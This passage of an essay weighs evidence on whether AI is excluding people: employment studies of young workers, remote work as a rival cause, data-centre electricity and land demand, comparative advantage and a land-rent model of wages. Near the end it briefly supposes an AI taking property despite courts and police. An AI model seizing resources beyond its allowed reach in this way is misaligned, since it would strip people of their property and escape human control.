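The study that has drawn the most attention is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August. The economists used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for other companies, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

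Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. The shortfall in the exposed jobs is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19 percent

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group. The gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left.

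The exposure scores came first, but the economists chose which age groups to emphasise after seeing some of the employment data. The figures since the paper's first version, in August 2025, are a fairer test. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in the data up to July 2025, and it could have closed over the following year. The pattern also appeared with five other indices, two of which predate ChatGPT.

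Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they report several reasons for doubt. The most exposed occupations employed about 18 percent fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept up with the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halves this figure to about 9 percent. The exposed occupations had also been falling behind since a boom in mid-2020. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups reached 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

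Other government records match the payroll data more closely. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The main cause was again a drop in hiring.

### Recent graduates and remote work

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, report that Robert Fairlie and J. Wu studied recent US college graduates in September 2026 and found no significant relative increase in their unemployment. This does not necessarily contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but becomes a nursing assistant is missing from an exposed occupation without being unemployed. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front*, an earlier comparison of five exposure measures, also found no clear signs of disruption.

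*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers a more direct challenge, attributing much of the decline in junior hiring to working from home. New employees need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder remotely. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations by these two traits have a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings), so a study that considers only AI may be picking up the effects of remote work.

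Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a large fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

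The timing gives their explanation some support. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, also notes that youth unemployment started to rise before AI spread quickly.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a measure of remote work to their analysis in reply, the relative decline for the most exposed young workers shrank only from about 18 to 15 percent. They also found that among jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, growth was slower where exposure to AI was higher. This is a good way to separate the explanations, because remote work should not make a bank reluctant to train a teller. AI exposure still predicted a decline when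 they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and the seniority of each job.

Remote work and AI have probably both reduced junior hiring, but we cannot tell from these studies how much each contributed. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their data end in 2025.

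### What employment can and cannot show

Rost and Stephany's experiment comes closer to measuring whether AI and a person are substitutes. In the summer of 2026 they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. They told each manager, at random, either that the work was standardised or that it required judgement. Managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring someone was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the work required judgement.

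One of the predictions that Rost and Stephany registered in advance failed. They expected managers to say that AI would lead them to hire a larger number of experienced workers over the next two years. Managers expected to hire fewer, although they expected a larger fall in the hiring of beginners. Anyone can compare those answers with the firms' actual hiring up to the summer of 2028.

Even a perfect employment study would show only whether AI takes over tasks. The exposed occupations accounted for about 57 percent of the young workers in the payroll data at the start. Their decline and the growth of the other occupations changed total employment in this age group by roughly

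0.57 × (−11) + 0.43 × 10 ≈ −2 percent

Most of the lost jobs were matched by jobs elsewhere, though not necessarily for the same people or at the same pay. None of these studies measures whether the people who were not hired could still afford to live.

### Electricity

In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 percent of the world's total. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, or just under 3 percent. These figures include data centres that stream films and keep bank records, so AI's share is smaller.

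Data centres use a much higher share of electricity in some places. In Ireland, they took 21 percent of metered electricity in 2023, while urban homes took 18 percent, according to the Central Statistics Office. For several years the grid operator accepted hardly any new data centres around Dublin, so the shortage restricted data centres before it restricted households.

There is good evidence that data centres have raised some electricity costs in the United States. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and in Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power stations for being available. The auction for the year from June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of this to existing and expected data centres. PJM serves roughly 65 million people, so the $9.3 billion comes to about $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it.

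Higher electricity demand can raise bills, but it can also lower them by spreading the cost of power lines over more customers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that growing demand had recently tended to lower average retail prices in US states.

The PJM auction shows that data centres and households can draw on the same scarce electricity supply. But they compete in the ecologist's sense only if electricity also limits the number of people. It would, for example, if higher bills caused more people to die in heatwaves because they could not afford to run a fan. Researchers could check this by comparing deaths in similar towns whose bills rose by different amounts.

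Electricity also differs from the phosphate in a flask because companies can produce more of it. A high auction price encourages them to build power stations, which takes years. If prices fall once those stations open, the delay in construction caused the shortage. The argument for exclusion is stronger if AI companies also take all the new supply and prices keep rising.

### Land

Bardi expected people and AI to compete for sunlit land, and a rough calculation shows how far off that is. Suppose solar farms produced all the electricity that the agency projects for data centres in 2030, and each hectare yielded half a gigawatt-hour a year. They would cover

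945,000/0.5 ≈ 1.9 million hectares

This area is equal to roughly 0.1 percent of the world's cropland, which covers about 1.6 billion hectares. Much of the area could be desert or rooftops instead.

The small share is weaker evidence against Bardi than it looks, because the projection implies that data centres double their use about every five years. At that rate, they would cover all the cropland after ten more doublings, or about 50 years. Companies would run short of good sites, materials and customers long before then, and those limits are a stronger argument against Bardi than how little land data centres need now.

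### Comparative advantage

Many economists doubt that AI could leave people without work, even if it became better than people at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo made famous in 1817.

Suppose a machine can write 60 reports or cook 6 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. The machine is better at both. But in the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could write 10 reports, whereas the person could write only half a report in the time she takes. Both therefore gain if they trade at 4 reports per meal. The person can cook for an hour and get 8 reports for her 2 meals, instead of writing 1 herself. The machine's owner gives up 8 reports for the 2 meals, instead of the 20 the machine could write in the time it would need to cook them.

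This is correct, but it does not show whether the person can live on what she earns. If anyone can rent a machine for $30 an hour, no customer will pay her more than $10 an hour to cook, because the machine can cook in 20 minutes the 2 meals she cooks in an hour. She can then earn at most $20,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year. If the rent of a machine falls to $3 an hour, she can earn at most $2,000. Reports and cooking become cheaper for her too, but if the land for her food and housing still costs $3,000 a year, her wages no longer cover it.

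She would still gain from trade in the economist's sense, because she would be even worse off without it. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after farmers bought tractors, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People differ from horses in that they can own property and vote for a share of what it produces.

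### Who owns the land

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered an economy in which machines come to dominate human labour. They argued that, under plausible conditions, a government could compensate those who lose out through taxes that do not discourage production. They also speculated about how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny". The phrase refers to Thomas Malthus, who thought population growth would keep most people's incomes close to the minimum they need to survive.

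A simplified model with invented figures shows how an economy could lead to either outcome. Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and workers, and machines count as workers because they can do everything people do. Competition then gives half of the output to workers and half to landowners. The economy has 100 units of land and 100 people, each of whom needs 0.2 units of output to survive.

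| | No machines | 9,900 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wage of each worker | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total rent from land | 50 | 500 |

Output rises tenfold, but wages fall to a quarter of what a person needs. People who live only on their wages will die out. If the 100 people own the land equally, however, each receives 5 units of rent, and everyone is far richer than before. If a few people own it, a tax of 3 percent on rent would be enough to keep everyone else alive, because

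100 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 15, and 15/500 = 3 percent

Such a tax would not reduce output, since the amount of land stays the same however heavily a government taxes it.

Wages fall partly because the supply of land is fixed. If people could create land as easily as they create machines, so that there were 10,000 units of it, output would be 10,000 and the wage would still be 0.5. Wages would also fall less if machines could not do every job. Rich customers might insist on human nurses, for instance, and could afford to hire more of them as output grew.

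In this model, people are therefore excluded only if cheap machines can replace them in all work, something they need is in fixed supply, and they neither own any of it nor receive help from those who do. If AI systems owned the land, governments could collect taxes only if they could still make AI systems pay. Ownership protects people only while courts and police enforce it, so it offers little protection against an AI that can take property despite them.

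### What would count for and against exclusion

These observations would support the claim that AI is excluding people:

- In countries where machines do most of the work, the incomes of people without property, including benefits and help from relatives, fall below the cost of food and housing.
- AI companies keep acquiring farmland and electricity at prices that those people cannot pay.
- More people die, or fewer have children, as a result, and this reverses where a government provides more food or power.

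The last of these matches the ecologist's test of adding phosphate to see whether an alga grows faster. It is needed because birth rates in rich countries had already fallen before ChatGPT, so low birth rates alone are not evidence about AI.

The claim would lose support if machines came to do most work while even the poorest people could afford at least as much food, housing and electricity as before. It would also lose support if AI's use of land and power levelled off while both were still plentiful, or if people's income from property and from taxes on AI rose along with rents. Neither job losses among young programmers nor another doubling of data centres' electricity use would settle the matter.

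A proponent could make the claim testable by setting a date and a threshold. She might predict that by 2040, in the ten countries with the most computing power per person, the poorest fifth of households will be able to buy less food, housing and electricity than they can today. If AI's electricity use has grown tenfold by then and those households can buy more, her prediction has failed. She may reply that exclusion will take longer, but she should then say what delayed it and give a new date.
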